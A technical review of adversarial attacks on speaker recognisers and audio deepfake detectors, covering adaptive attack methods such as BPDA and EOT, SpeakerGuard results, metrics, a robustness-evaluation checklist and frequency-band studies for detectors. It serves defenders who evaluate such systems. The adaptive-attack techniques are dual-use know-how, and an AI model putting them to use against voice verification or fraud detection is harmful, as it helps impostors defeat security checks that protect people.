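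For small perturbations, an attacker with an L-infinity limit ε can raise the loss by at most ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. If the gradient resembles noise with equal energy from 0 to 8 kHz, a 4 kHz cutoff halves its energy and divides its typical value by √2. Raising ε by 3 dB restores the full effect, the same increase as for a perturbation spread evenly over the range. Real recognisers respond more strongly to some frequencies than others, so the 3 dB figure is only a starting point for a measurement.

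The same reasoning covers band-pass filters, down-sampling and mean smoothing, which are also linear.

### Defences without a usable gradient

Rounding is harder to attack because its output stays constant and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. Athalye and colleagues solve this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real defence g to compute the output, but uses the gradient of a smooth substitute ĝ to choose the next step. If the defence leaves its input nearly unchanged, the simplest substitute is ĝ(x) = x, which ignores the defence when computing the gradient.

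The substitute works well for rounding. Suppose the defence rounds samples to multiples of 512 and the attacker may change each by 65, as in the 2022 comparison of defences for speaker recognition. About one sample in eight is close enough to a boundary for the attacker to push it across, which changes its rounded value by 512. The average change after rounding is therefore still about 65. The approximation is worse in quiet passages, where nearly every sample rounds to zero.

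Random defences need another technique, expectation over transformation (EOT). One draw of the noise gives a gradient that may be useless for the next draw, so the attacker averages over R draws:

gradient ≈ (1/R) · Σ ∇_d L( f(g_j(x + d)), y ), summed over j = 1, …, R.

The random error in this average shrinks with the square root of R, so 100 draws reduce it to a tenth of its single-draw value. A tester can check the attack by fixing the noise to one known draw. If the attack still fails, something other than randomness stopped it, and the tester should look for a mistake.

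Defences that pass the recording through many rounds of computation can make the gradient vanish or explode. Against these defences, Athalye and colleagues search only among inputs that the defence leaves unchanged, so they don't need a gradient through all the rounds.

The attacker also has to choose the right loss to optimise. Tramèr and colleagues found tests in which even a perfect search could have failed, because improving the loss did not necessarily make the attack more successful. The adaptive test of LMD had a similar fault, since it raised only one of the two scores that the detector compares. Against detectors, Tramèr and colleagues often did well by picking an ordinary input from another class and altering the attack input to produce similar activations inside the network.

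### What the adaptive attacks broke in SpeakerGuard

Chen and colleagues built the SpeakerGuard software for their 2022 comparison. After the non-adaptive tests, they attacked each defensive transformation again, this time including it in the attack. The black-box attacks sent their queries through the defended system.

| Transformation | White-box technique | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Low-pass, band-pass, down-sampling, mean and median smoothing | Exact gradient | Less effective than before |
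| Rounding | BPDA | Less effective than before |
| Variable-rate AAC and MP3 | BPDA | Accuracy under Carlini-Wagner (κ = 0) fell by 70 and 60 points |
| Opus, Speex, AMR, constant-rate AAC and MP3 | BPDA | No loss of accuracy under FGSM or PGD |
| Added noise, feature compression | EOT | Evaded, in some cases only with a higher confidence margin |

They did not run adaptive PGD against the low-pass filter, because ordinary PGD had already reduced its accuracy to 0%. The filter lost accuracy under the other adaptive attacks except SirenAttack, for which a limit of 0.002 was too small. At a limit of 0.02, accuracy with the filter was 58.0% under ordinary SirenAttack and 42.0% under the adaptive version. Accuracy with down-sampling and with mean smoothing each fell to 0% in the same test.

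Chen and colleagues also tried hidden voice attacks and synthetic speech, neither of which perturbs a recording in the usual sense. In a hidden voice attack, the attacker distorts a speaker's recording until people hear only noise but the system still recognises the speaker. One version, which reverses the sound in very short windows, succeeded 42.4% of the time against the low-pass filter and 78.5% once the attacker tuned it on the filtered system. Synthetic copies of a speaker's voice succeeded against the filter 88.6% of the time, or 92.8% when the attacker added a perturbation computed with the filter in place. Without a defence, both attacks succeeded about 96% of the time.

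The constant-rate codecs appear to have been the most successful defence in the study. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which has no limit on perturbation size, still reduced accuracy, but only with much louder perturbations. The SNR was 33 to 35 dB for constant-rate AAC and MP3, compared with 53 dB for the ordinary attack. The variable-rate versions lowered the SNR by at most 4.1 dB.

The likely reason is that BPDA used a poor substitute for constant-rate codecs, treating their output as equal to their input. These codecs change the waveform much more than rounding or variable-rate codecs do, and can shift it slightly in time. Chen and colleagues suggest aligning the input and output waveforms or finding a closer substitute, but leave both to future work.

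An attacker who knows about the codec can ignore it. Ordinary PGD, computed without any codec, defeated AMR most of the time, and it left accuracy below 3% with constant-rate AAC and almost at zero with constant-rate MP3, even though all three codecs resisted BPDA.

Black-box attacks gave a different ranking of the defences. Adaptive FAKEBOB cut accuracy from 76.4% to 23.1% with constant-rate AAC and from 71.1% to 54.2% with constant-rate MP3, but it was no more effective against the variable-rate versions than it was before adaptation. Changes in bit rate probably make its gradient estimates unreliable. Added noise and feature compression also held up against most black-box attacks for the same reason. They suit a system whose model really is private, but hardly one built on a public model.

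### Feature compression with adversarial training

Feature compression takes the frames of features that the recogniser computes from the sound, clusters similar frames with k-means, and replaces each cluster with its average. At a ratio of 0.2, 100 frames become 20. The clusters' starting points are random, so the result varies from run to run.

Chen and colleagues combined several transformations with adversarial training on a network that tells 251 speakers apart. The table gives accuracy. The attack was computed through the whole system and, where the defence was random, averaged over 50 random draws of the defence.

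| Defence | Ordinary speech | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 95.7% | 58.2% | 53.8% |
| … with rounding | 95.7% | 72.1% | 64.1% |
| … with added noise | 95.6% | 61.1% | 59.2% |
| … with mean smoothing | 93.6% | 53.8% | 43.1% |
| … with median smoothing | 92.8% | 49.8% | 44.1% |
| … with down-sampling | 95.3% | 51.4% | 44.1% |
| … with feature compression | 97.8% | 93.7% | 85.5% |

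Smoothing and down-sampling made adversarial training worse. Tramèr and colleagues saw the same effect with several image defences: if the added defence makes the attack used in training fail, the model never learns to resist strong perturbations. With the low-pass filter, training failed altogether, and the network recognised only 2% of ordinary test recordings. The loss of high frequencies probably didn't cause this, since the network trained well with down-sampling, which also removes them.

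Accuracy with feature compression fell from 85.5% to 60.6% under a stronger attack. Chen and colleagues used 1,000 of the recordings and varied the number of draws, the number of steps and the step size until accuracy stopped falling, which took 275 draws, 100 steps and a step size of one twentieth of the limit. Accuracy with adversarial training alone levelled off at 47.0%, so the advantage of feature compression shrank to 13.62 percentage points, less than half the gap in the table.

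They also point out that the attacker needs 27,500 gradient computations instead of 100, but this matters little to someone who runs the attack on their own copy of the model. The large number of possible random choices adds little protection either. There are more than 10²⁰ ways to pick 20 starting frames out of 100, but averaging over 275 draws was enough for the attack.

Feature compression still has the best adaptive result in this comparison. It raised accuracy under the Kenansville attack from almost zero to 39.9%, but it did not stop the Carlini-Wagner attack. At a confidence margin of 25, the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded nearly every time, although its perturbation was clearly audible, with an SNR of 15.6 dB.

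### Signs of a false result

Some results are impossible if the attack works properly, so they point to a mistake in the test. Most of the signs in the table come from Athalye and colleagues and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*.

| Sign | Why it is suspicious | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One step does more damage than many | The longer attack could have stopped after one step | Sabre, an image defence |
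| A transfer or black-box attack beats the direct one | The direct attacker has more information | Constant-rate codecs under BPDA |
| Success does not rise with the perturbation limit | A larger limit includes every smaller perturbation | Neural codecs in front of Whisper, in Prescott's test |
| Success is still rising when the attack stops | The attacker can run more steps | Feature compression before tuning |
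| An attack without a limit still fails | The attacker could replace the recording | Dompteur at its strongest setting, with no success in 50 attempts |
| Random noise of the same size finds errors that the attack missed | A directed search should do better | – |

*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) reports that changing one line of code was enough to break the Sabre defence. Sabre's original test had already given higher accuracy under 100 steps of PGD than under a single step of FGSM, and it included no adaptive attack.

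The comparisons between numbers of steps apply only to attacks computed through the defence. An attack that ignores the defence can do less damage with more steps, even when the test has no errors. For example, Bai and colleagues ran the ordinary momentum attack against the purifier DAP and measured an equal error rate of 28.2% after 50 steps and 20.3% after 200.

A defence needs these checks even when there is a good explanation for why it should work. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) shows that an image defence had very little robustness even though its gradients looked meaningful to people. Its designers might reasonably have taken those gradients as a sign that it processed images as people do.

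### Accuracy, averages and the worst case

A test needs at least two numbers, the clean accuracy and the accuracy under attack, both measured with the defence in place. The accuracy under attack should count a recording as correct only if the system withstands every attack on it. Suppose one attack fools the system on half of the recordings and another fools it on the other half. Each attack alone leaves 50% accuracy, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on every recording.

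Chen and colleagues combine the two accuracies into an R1 score, their harmonic mean:

R1 = 2 · A_b · A_a / (A_b + A_a),

where A_b is the accuracy on ordinary speech and A_a the average accuracy over all the attacks. The low-pass filter has A_b = 96.9% and R1 = 38.2%. Solving for A_a gives

A_a = R1 · A_b / (2 · A_b − R1) = 38.2 · 96.9 / (193.8 − 38.2) = 23.8%.

The filter's accuracy was 0% in 13 of the 22 attack settings. Because the attacker chooses the setting, the average does not mean that the filter saves about a quarter of attacked recordings. R1 is 0 when calculated from the worst case instead of the average.

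The average also depends on how often the tester counts similar attacks. Twelve of the 22 settings are versions of PGD. If each of the seven attacks counts once, with its settings averaged, A_a rises to 37.0% and R1 to 53.5%.

R1 also weights ordinary and attacked speech equally, although the filter adds errors on ordinary speech whether or not anyone attacks.

### Equal error rate or a fixed threshold

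The EER usually understates the danger to a verifier or deepfake detector because it is measured at a threshold reset for the attacked recordings. Suppose a bank's verifier rejects 2.4% of genuine customers, and an attack on impostors' recordings raises the EER to 9.35%. The threshold for that EER would reject 9.35% of genuine customers, so it is stricter than the bank's. At its own threshold, the bank therefore accepts at least 9.35% of the attacks and probably more. An EER of 80% likewise corresponds to a threshold that nobody would use, since it would reject 80% of genuine recordings.

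The tester should fix the threshold on ordinary speech, with the defence switched on, and then report the share of attacks that pass. Bai and colleagues do this for FAKEBOB but give an equal error rate (EER) for the other attacks. Their two figures for one-step PnP-Diff, 3.4% and 4.45%, are not comparable, because one is the share of attacks that pass and the other is an EER.

### How audible is the attack?

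The SNR measures only the size of a perturbation. Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality (PESQ), the standard quality score in several of the studies above, comes closer to measuring how the perturbation sounds. It converts the original and altered recordings into estimates of loudness at each frequency and moment, compares them and returns a score between −0.5 and 4.5, where higher is better.

In the 2022 comparison, the quietest Carlini-Wagner perturbations had an SNR of 53 dB and a PESQ score of 4.24. FGSM had an SNR of 28.5 dB and a PESQ score of 2.23. Kenansville's SNR was much lower, at 8.7 dB, but its PESQ score of 1.87 was only slightly worse than FGSM's. Kenansville removes parts of the speech instead of adding noise, and SNR counts both as the same kind of error.

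The SNR can be even more misleading for codecs, because a codec can produce a waveform that differs greatly from the original yet sounds similar. Bai and colleagues compared purified recordings using a version of the SNR that ignores overall loudness. Added noise scored 12.4 dB and SpeechTokenizer, a neural codec, scored −1.4 dB. On PESQ, however, the codec scored higher, with 1.99 against 1.44 for the noise.

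Chen and colleagues point out that nobody knows how closely these scores match what people hear in adversarial recordings. A listening test can answer that if its question fits the attack. For a voice assistant, the question is whether people in the room notice anything odd. For a cloned voice on the phone, it is whether the speech sounds natural to someone who has never heard the original. The test also needs enough answers to distinguish detection from guessing. If listeners pick the altered recording out of two, guessing gives 60 or more correct answers out of 100 about 3% of the time.

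### What probabilistic verification can guarantee

Surviving a finite set of attacks doesn't prove that a defence is safe, so some researchers try to calculate a bound on its errors. Kushnir, Kozodae and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models*, do this for deepfake detectors. Their method, PV-VASM, treats the detector as a black box and estimates how often a random change to a recording would reverse the detector's decision.

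For a low-pass filter, the software draws a cutoff at random between 2.5 and 3 kHz, filters the recording and notes Z, the probability that the detector gives to the correct class. The decision is wrong when Z is below ½. Chernoff's inequality limits how often that happens:

P(Z < ½) ≤ E(e^(tZ)) · e^(−t/2), for any t < 0.

The software cannot compute the expectation E exactly, so it estimates the right-hand side from k groups of n draws, takes the largest of the k estimates and divides it by a safety factor δ, usually 0.9. The chance that this result is still smaller than the true right-hand side is at most

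( 1 / (1 + n(1 − δ)²/c²) )^k,

where c is the standard deviation of e^(tZ) divided by its mean. More groups make this chance smaller.

Kushnir and colleagues tested the detector Wav2Vec2-AASIST on 300 recordings from ASVspoof 5, a standard collection of real and synthetic speech. Most tests used 20,000 draws per recording. The table shows the share of recordings for which the method put the probability of an error below 1%.

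| Random change | Share of recordings |
|---|---|
| Low-pass filter, cutoff 2.5–3 kHz | 99.0% |
| High-pass filter, cutoff 0.5–1 kHz | 87.3% |
| Low-pass filter, change of volume and added noise together | 61.7% |
| Background noise, SNR 15–30 dB (6,000 draws) | 38.7% |
| Echo of a random room | 8.7% |

A low share does not prove that the detector fails, because the bound may be much higher than the true error rate. Kushnir and colleagues say that it is hard to tell a detector that fails from a bound that is too high.

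The method can also use randomly drawn sentences to compute an upper bound on how often the detector accepts a generator's speech as real. For the generator CosyVoice, the bound fell from 52.4% to 26.6% after further training the detector on some of CosyVoice's speech. For ElevenLabs, a commercial generator, it fell from 33.1% to 20.0%. Each bound applies only to the generator and settings that produced the samples.

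None of this covers adversarial perturbations, because the bound describes random draws and an attacker looks for the rare case that fails. Even an attacker who only draws at random gains from repetition. If one draw in a hundred succeeds, 100 independent draws give a 63% chance of at least one success. By contrast, the guarantee from randomised smoothing covers every perturbation below a certain size.

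The stated confidence is also less reliable than it looks, because the method estimates c from the same draws, using an approximation that can miss rare failures. Suppose the detector is wrong in one draw out of 10,000 and almost certain of the right answer in the rest. About one time in seven, 20,000 draws would contain no failures. The estimate of c would then be close to zero, and the method could report an error probability below one in 100,000, with a stated one-in-a-million chance that this limit is wrong. Larger limits, such as the 1% in the table, are much safer.

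### A checklist for judging a published defence

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* contains a long checklist and a warning not to follow it mindlessly, since a useless defence can pass every item. The questions below adapt the checklist to speech.

1. **Does the paper state the attacker's goal, knowledge, limit and route?** The attacker should know everything about the defence except fresh random draws.
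2. **Did the attack run through the complete system?** Every filter, codec and purifier belongs inside it.
3. **How did the tester handle steps without a gradient?** Look for a substitute that closely matches the real step. For a random defence, look for the number of draws and evidence that more would not help.
4. **If the defence raises an alarm, did the attack try to fool the recogniser and the alarm together?** The paper should also give the false alarm rate on ordinary recordings, including noisy ones.
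5. **Does doubling the number of steps change the result?** The tester should also have tried several step sizes.
6. **Does accuracy fall to zero, or to guessing, as the limit grows?** A single limit cannot show this.
7. **Did the tester also try attacks computed on the undefended model, and attacks without gradients?** If either does better than the adaptive attack, the adaptive attack is too weak.
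8. **Is the main result the worst case for each recording?** An average over attacks can hide a complete failure.
9. **What does the defence cost on ordinary speech?** The settings must be the same as in the attack test.
10. **Did the threshold stay fixed during the attack?** If the paper gives only an EER, the real number of accepted attacks is probably higher.
11. **How many recordings did the tester attack?** As with Dompteur, 50 failed attempts do not rule out an occasional success.
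12. **Did the researchers choose the model version and settings before they saw the test results?** Picking the best of many afterwards makes a defence look better than it is.
13. **Are earlier defences shown at their real strength?** The Sabre paper gave adversarial training 30% accuracy in a setting where the correct figure was above 90%.
14. **Can others run the code and the trained model?** When Athalye's team tested the nine image defences, rebuilding them took five times as long as attacking them.

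## Find out what a filter takes away from a deepfake detector

A 4 kHz cutoff does little harm to a speaker verifier after retraining, because the lower half of the frequency range still identifies the voice. The cutoff may do much more harm to a deepfake detector, which relies on traces of the program that generated the speech. Some programs leave these traces mainly in the frequencies that the filter removes. A filter meant to weaken perturbations could then help ordinary synthetic speech pass as real.

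The speech generator's vocoder is one source of high-frequency traces, as it often builds the waveform from a coarser signal in several steps. According to *Phonetically Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026), these steps can add faint tones and copies of lower frequencies, which are easiest to hear in the hiss of "s" and "f".

### Each generator leaves traces in different bands

In *An explainability study of the constant Q cepstral coefficient spoofing countermeasure*, Tak, Patino and colleagues (2020) located such traces by retraining simple statistical classifiers on many frequency ranges, moving each limit in steps of 400 Hz. They used ASVspoof 2019, a standard collection, and examined six of the 13 speech generators (A07 to A19) in its test set. The band from 7.6 to 8 kHz was enough to detect A07, A16 and A19 almost without error. The best evidence for detecting A13 and A14 was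 at low frequencies.

The high-frequency trace seems crude. Preliminary checks suggested that the highest frequencies were missing from the generators' output, or from the recordings used to train them. A low-pass filter erases this difference between fake and real speech because it removes those frequencies from real speech too.

No single setting worked for every generator. When Tak and colleagues changed the frequency scale of their features to emphasise low frequencies, the equal error rate for A13 fell from 26.2% to 4.2%, but for A19 it rose from 0.04% to 29.5%. A follow-up, *Spoofing Attack Detection using the Non-linear Fusion of Sub-band Classifiers* (2020), therefore combined several classifiers, each tuned to different attacks and bands.

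Salvi, Bestagini and Tubaro (2023), in *Towards Frequency Band Explainability in Synthetic Speech Detection*, found a similar split with a neural network that takes spectrograms as input. They removed the silences from the same collection and trained a separate copy of the network on each of five frequency bands. The table gives the share of recordings that three of the networks classified correctly. None of the networks was trained on speech from these generators.

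| Recordings | Full range | 0–1.6 kHz only | 6.4–8 kHz only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real speech | 69% | 78% | 71% |
| A07 | 100% | 63% | 100% |
| A16 | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| A19 | 100% | 86% | 100% |
| A13 | 30% | 87% | 53% |
| A14 | 67% | 92% | 64% |
| A17 | 56% | 87% | 74% |

Overall, the lowest band gave an AUC of 0.86 and the highest 0.79, compared with 0.76 for the full range and 0.62 to 0.72 for the bands in between. RawNet2, a second detector that works directly on the waveform, had an AUC of 0.98 with only the frequencies below 1.6 kHz, 0.91 with only those above 6.4 kHz and 0.95 with the full range.

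A low-pass filter looks better on these averages, but the low-band network missed 37% of the speech from the generator A07, all of which the full-range network caught. An attacker who can choose the generator would therefore choose one like A07.

### SONAR gives the high frequencies their own path

Hidekel, Lifshitz and colleagues (2026) argue in *SONAR* that neural networks learn low-frequency patterns first and neglect faint high-frequency traces. They also found that in real speech, the energy between 7 and 8 kHz tends to rise and fall with the energy below 4 kHz, with a correlation of about 0.6. In synthetic speech, the correlation was near zero or negative.

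Their detector, SONAR, uses this relationship. One path passes the recording to XLS-R, a network pre-trained on speech in 128 languages. The other path first applies 30 short filters that the detector learns in training. The weights of each filter add up to zero, so a constant signal gives no output and slow changes give little. A second copy of XLS-R then processes what remains. Training adds the following term to the usual loss:

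JS(p, q) for real speech, and 1 − JS(p, q) for synthetic speech.

Here p and q are the outputs of the two paths, rescaled to probabilities, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely different ones. The detector thus learns to produce similar outputs from the two paths for real speech and different outputs for synthetic speech.

On the In-the-Wild dataset, SONAR's equal error rate was 6.0% in the best of three runs and 6.8% on average, compared with 10.5% for a similar detector with one path. Part of the gain comes from the larger network, since a two-path version without the filters or the extra loss term had an error rate of 8.9%.

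Hidekel and colleagues then removed everything below 4 kHz from the test recordings and trained a simple classifier on each detector's internal representation. SONAR's training lowered the equal error rate from 32.5% to 26.6% for one design and from 29.8% to 26.1% for another. The ordinary detectors still did better than the 50% error rate of guessing, so calling them effectively blind to high-frequency traces, as Hidekel and colleagues do, is too strong. Frequencies above 4 kHz hold some evidence that carries over to new recordings, but far too little for a usable detector on their own.

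They also reduced the sampling rate of the test recordings from 16 kHz to 4 kHz, which leaves nothing above 2 kHz. The equal error rate rose from about 6% to about 50%. They take this as evidence that SONAR uses high-frequency traces, but a network can also fail because the input is unlike its training data. Fine-tuning on speech with the same bandwidth restored most of the accuracy, so the frequencies below 2 kHz must have held much more evidence than one would infer from the 50% error rate.

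### Removing one band from a trained detector

Wang and Yamagishi (2021), in *Investigating self-supervised front ends for speech spoofing countermeasures*, removed one frequency band at a time from the test recordings without retraining the detectors. The table compares the equal error rates of two detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019, one that computes its features with a bank of equally wide filters and one that uses a fine-tuned XLS-R. The 2021 test set contains many compressed recordings and a wider range of sources.

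| Band removed | Filter bank, 2019 | XLS-R, 2019 | Filter bank, 2021 | XLS-R, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 2.1% | 25.2% | 4.5% |
| 0–0.8 kHz | 16.0% | 29.9% | 27.4% | 33.9% |
| 0.8–2.4 kHz | 9.0% | 4.8% | 31.4% | 13.4% |
| 2.4–4.0 kHz | 9.8% | 4.0% | 32.7% | 5.6% |
| 4.0–5.6 kHz | 12.0% | 3.0% | 32.0% | 4.6% |
| 5.6–7.2 kHz | 46.0% | 3.1% | 53.6% | 4.2% |
| 7.2–8.0 kHz | 34.0% | 3.2% | 43.7% | 4.4% |

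The filter-bank detector depends on the frequencies above 5.6 kHz, and it does badly on the 2021 recordings even when no band is removed. The XLS-R detector hardly uses those frequencies and does well on both sets. Wang and Yamagishi suggest that pre-training on varied speech makes XLS-R sensitive to speech sounds and insensitive to the recording channel. They also suspect that the high-frequency traces in ASVspoof 2019 are missing from other collections.

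Hidekel's team treats the same preference for low frequencies as a weakness, but the results are compatible. High frequencies can add useful evidence when they are intact, and a detector that depends on them fails if they are missing or degraded.

Ge, Wang and Yamagishi (2026), in *What Do Deepfake Audio Detectors Hear?*, repeated the test on recordings that mix speech with a background sound, either of which may be synthetic. They again filtered only the test recordings. The table shows equal error rates for three of their four detectors. The Whisper detector is a classifier built on the encoder of the Whisper speech recogniser.

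| Band removed | XLS-R, fake sound | XLS-R, fake speech | Whisper, fake speech | Qwen2-Audio, fake speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 21.2% | 23.2% | 23.3% |
| 0–0.8 kHz | 12.8% | 32.5% | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| 0.8–2.4 kHz | 11.4% | 23.7% | 24.0% | 24.7% |
| 2.4–4.0 kHz | 9.0% | 24.8% | 26.1% | 23.5% |
| 4.0–5.6 kHz | 10.4% | 23.3% | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| 5.6–7.2 kHz | 13.2% | 24.7% | 24.9% | 21.8% |
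| 7.2–8.0 kHz | 26.2% | 22.4% | 28.4% | 21.3% |

When only the background sound was fake, removing the top band hurt all four detectors' performance most. When only the speech was fake, XLS-R's performance fell most without the lowest band and Whisper's fell most without the top band, while Qwen2-Audio improved slightly without the top band. Removing that band mainly reduced Qwen2-Audio's high-confidence mistakes. Ge and colleagues suggest that the top band mostly carries information about the background sound, which was real in these recordings.

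They conclude that the encoder determines which frequencies a detector uses. But Qwen2-Audio, which also has a Whisper encoder, reacted differently from the Whisper detector, so the encoder can't be the only factor.

The high error rates for fake speech come largely from one generator, SoulX-Podcast, which was absent from the training data. XLS-R had an equal error rate of 36.7% on SoulX-Podcast speech but 4.6% and 4.1% on the other two sources. The band results are not broken down by source, so they may be a poor guide to generators that the detectors can recognise.

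### Why a detector can do better without the high band

A detector that relies on high-frequency traces of synthesis may miss synthetic speech once a codec or telephone line has damaged those traces, or it may mistake the damage for a trace. Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, saw the second mistake in three recent detectors, which gave heavily compressed real speech high scores for being fake. A bank using such a detector could reject genuine customers who call on a poor line.

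Detectors can also overfit to the high-frequency band by learning a quirk of the generators in the training data that new generators lack. Filtering out the band removes the quirk, but also removes any useful evidence in that band.

In *Low Pass Filtering and Bandwidth Extension for Robust Anti-spoofing Countermeasure*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained detectors on low frequencies only, with six cutoffs from 1.6 to 5.6 kHz. On speech that had passed through telephone systems, detectors with any cutoff above 2.4 kHz did better than those using the full frequency range, and cutoffs between 3.2 and 4 kHz worked best. The table gives equal error rates for one network, ResNet18, with cutoffs between 3.2 and 4 kHz. In the last row, a second network fills in the missing upper frequencies by estimating them from the lower ones.

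| Input | Telephone speech | Clean speech | Telephone, silence removed | Clean, silence removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full range | 3.32% | 1.46% | 20.17% | 13.06% |
| Upper mel bands dropped | 2.47% | 1.50% | 19.91% | 18.24% |
| Low-pass filter | 3.04% | 1.53% | 19.08% | 16.64% |
| Low-pass filter, upper range guessed | 2.54% | 1.45% | 15.23% | 15.08% |

Dropping the upper mel bands removed about a quarter of the errors on telephone speech and made no real difference on clean speech. The gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the cutoff from results on the same test sets.

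The last two columns show how much these detectors relied on silence. With silence removed, restricting the frequency range clearly worsened detection on clean speech, so the upper frequencies of the speech itself held evidence. Salvi's team found the opposite on the same collection, also with silence removed, but their full-range network was weak, which left more room for improvement.

### Hide the high band during part of the training

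A defender can also train a detector to cope with missing high frequencies without giving them up. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Variability and Multi-Viewed Self-Supervised Representations to Tackle the ASVspoof5 Deepfake Challenge*, noticed that some test recordings in ASVspoof 5 contained nothing above 4 or 7 kHz. Their method, Freqmask, imitates this in training:

1. Pick a recording for masking with a probability of 30%.
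2. Compute its STFT.
3. Choose a cutoff of 4, 5, 6 or 7 kHz at random, and set everything above it to zero.
4. Convert the result back to a waveform and train on it as usual.

When trained with added noise, music and room echo but no masking, the detector had an equal error rate of 1.51%. Adding an ordinary low-pass filter to the augmentation lowered this to 1.46%, while adding Freqmask lowered it to 1.21%. Masking half of the recordings gave 1.37%, perhaps because the detector was then trained on too little of the full frequency range.

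These figures come from a preliminary test set of about 41,000 recordings, on which the team could test its choices repeatedly. Its final system, which combined seven detectors, had an equal error rate of 0.55% on that set and 7.72% on the full set of 681,000. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that some of their conclusions may not hold on the full set, so the benefit of Freqmask is still uncertain.

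*Unmasking Deepfakes* (2025) describes another mask, which hides squares, wide bands or single frequencies of the STFT. A defender who knows the phone line's frequency range can also train on exactly that range. In *Explainable-by-Design Audio Deepfake Detection via Wiener-Hopf Linear Prediction* (2026), a detector did badly on speech limited to 300–3,400 Hz, but fine-tuning reduced its equal error rate to a very low level on one collection, FakeOrReal.

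### Test your own detector band by band

A defender considering a filter needs the results of two tests. Filtering only the test recordings shows which frequencies the current detector uses, and retraining the detector without a band shows whether the other frequencies could replace that band.

1. Choose at least two collections. One should resemble the training data, and another should contain new generators and the codecs or phone lines that the system will face. Keep a third for the final check.
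2. Record the equal error rate and the deployed threshold on unfiltered speech. List the results for each generator separately.
3. Remove one band at a time from the real and the synthetic test recordings alike. The six bands in the Ge study are a reasonable start. Then apply the planned low-pass filter, because losing several bands together can do more harm than losing each one separately.
4. Report both kinds of error at the old threshold as well as the equal error rate.
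5. Remove the same band from the training recordings, retrain and test again. Use at least three random starting points.
6. Choose the cutoff from these results, then test it once on the third collection.

A test by Staněk and colleagues shows why step 4 matters. They replaced most of a detector's internal representation of silence with an average taken from real recordings. The detector's equal error rate rose only from 4.1% to 5.1%, but at the old threshold it accepted 99.99% of the deepfakes, because the change moved nearly all the scores towards "real" while mostly preserving their order.

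Several starting points are necessary because results vary by chance between training runs. In the low-frequency study by Wang and colleagues, three runs of the same full-range network on clean speech gave equal error rates of 1.15%, 1.48% and 1.76%. At three runs each, step 5 takes 18 training runs for the six bands, three for the planned filter and three for the full range.

| Errors after filtering only the test speech | Errors after retraining | What to do |
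|---|---|---|
| Little change | Little change | The filter is safe for these generators |
| Large increase | Little change | Use the filter only with the retrained detector |
| Large increase | Large increase | Keep the band |
| Little change | Large increase | Look for a fault in the retraining |

The defender should read this table separately for each generator and each collection. If the filter is safe for most generators but makes the detector miss speech from one like A07, the bank can still filter the copy of the recording that goes to its speaker verifier and give the detector the original.

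## Carry the defences over to a deepfake detector

All the defences so far change fine details of the sound or of the model, and a deepfake detector may need those same details as evidence. Yet the detector needs protection as much as the other systems do. In *Adversarial Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures of Automatic Speaker Verification*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2019) ran what they describe as the first adversarial attacks on such detectors. Their strongest PGD attack raised the equal error rate of one network, LCNN, from 3.9% to 93.1%. Five listeners compared 50 of the perturbed recordings with the originals and could tell them apart no better than by guessing.

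The results below mostly come from different studies than those on speaker recognition, so comparisons between the two tasks are rough.

### Smoothing the spectrogram

A year later, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2020) tried smoothing and adversarial training in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures of ASV*. Unlike the smoothing used on speaker recognisers, which works on the waveform, theirs works on the spectrogram. It replaces each point with the mean, the median or a weighted (Gaussian) average of its neighbours in time and frequency, which blurs fine detail at high and low frequencies alike.

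The table gives the accuracy of VGG, one of their two networks, under ten-step PGD. The test speech came from the same generators as the training speech.

| Test recordings | Ordinary network | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 99.99% | 99.99% |
| Attacked | 37.1% | 98.6% |
| Attacked, median smoothing | 92.7% | 99.0% |
| Attacked, mean smoothing | 94.0% | 99.2% |
| Attacked, Gaussian smoothing | 84.4% | 87.2% |

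Smoothing seems to work far better here than on the speaker recogniser, where mean smoothing left accuracy at 0% under PGD. One likely reason is that this attack changes each point of the spectrogram separately, so averaging neighbouring points partly cancels the changes.

The 94.0% is less impressive than it looks, because about 90% of the recordings in this test set are synthetic and a detector that called everything synthetic would be right about 90% of the time. The attacker also knew nothing about the smoothing. An informed attacker could compute the gradient through the mean and Gaussian versions exactly, as with a low-pass filter.

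Wu and colleagues give no results for smoothing on unperturbed speech, but the last column provides indirect evidence of its effect. After adversarial training, the attack hardly harmed the network, yet Gaussian smoothing lowered its accuracy from 98.6% to 87.2%, so most of that drop must come from the smoothing's effect on the speech itself.

### Purification and the traces of synthesis

Brusca, in *Exploring Signal Purification against Adversarial Attacks for Speech Deepfake Detection*, a master's thesis from the Politecnico di Milano, tested three purifiers:

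- DEMUCS, a network that removes background noise.
- SepFormer, a network built to separate speakers, here in a version trained to remove noise and echo.
- DISCO, a purifier for images that Brusca adapted to spectrograms. It learned to turn recordings attacked with FGSM back into the originals.

Brusca computed FGSM and 15-step PGD attacks on the detector RawNet2, with a limit of 0.002 per sample, and also used them unchanged against a ResNet. The table gives balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on real and on synthetic speech, so a detector that gives every recording the same answer scores 50%.

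| Purifier | RawNet2, ordinary speech | RawNet2, PGD | ResNet, ordinary speech | ResNet, transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 4.6% | 84.2% | 74.8% |
| DEMUCS | 87.2% | 6.5% | 80.3% | 75.4% |
| SepFormer | 77.5% | 50.2% | 65.3% | 54.4% |
| DISCO | 84.5% | 20.9% | 84.6% | 79.9% |

The thesis highlights a gain of up to 45 percentage points, but this is SepFormer's improvement from 4.6% to 50.2%, which is no better than chance. A purifier that replaced every recording with silence would also raise an attacked detector from almost always wrong to 50%.

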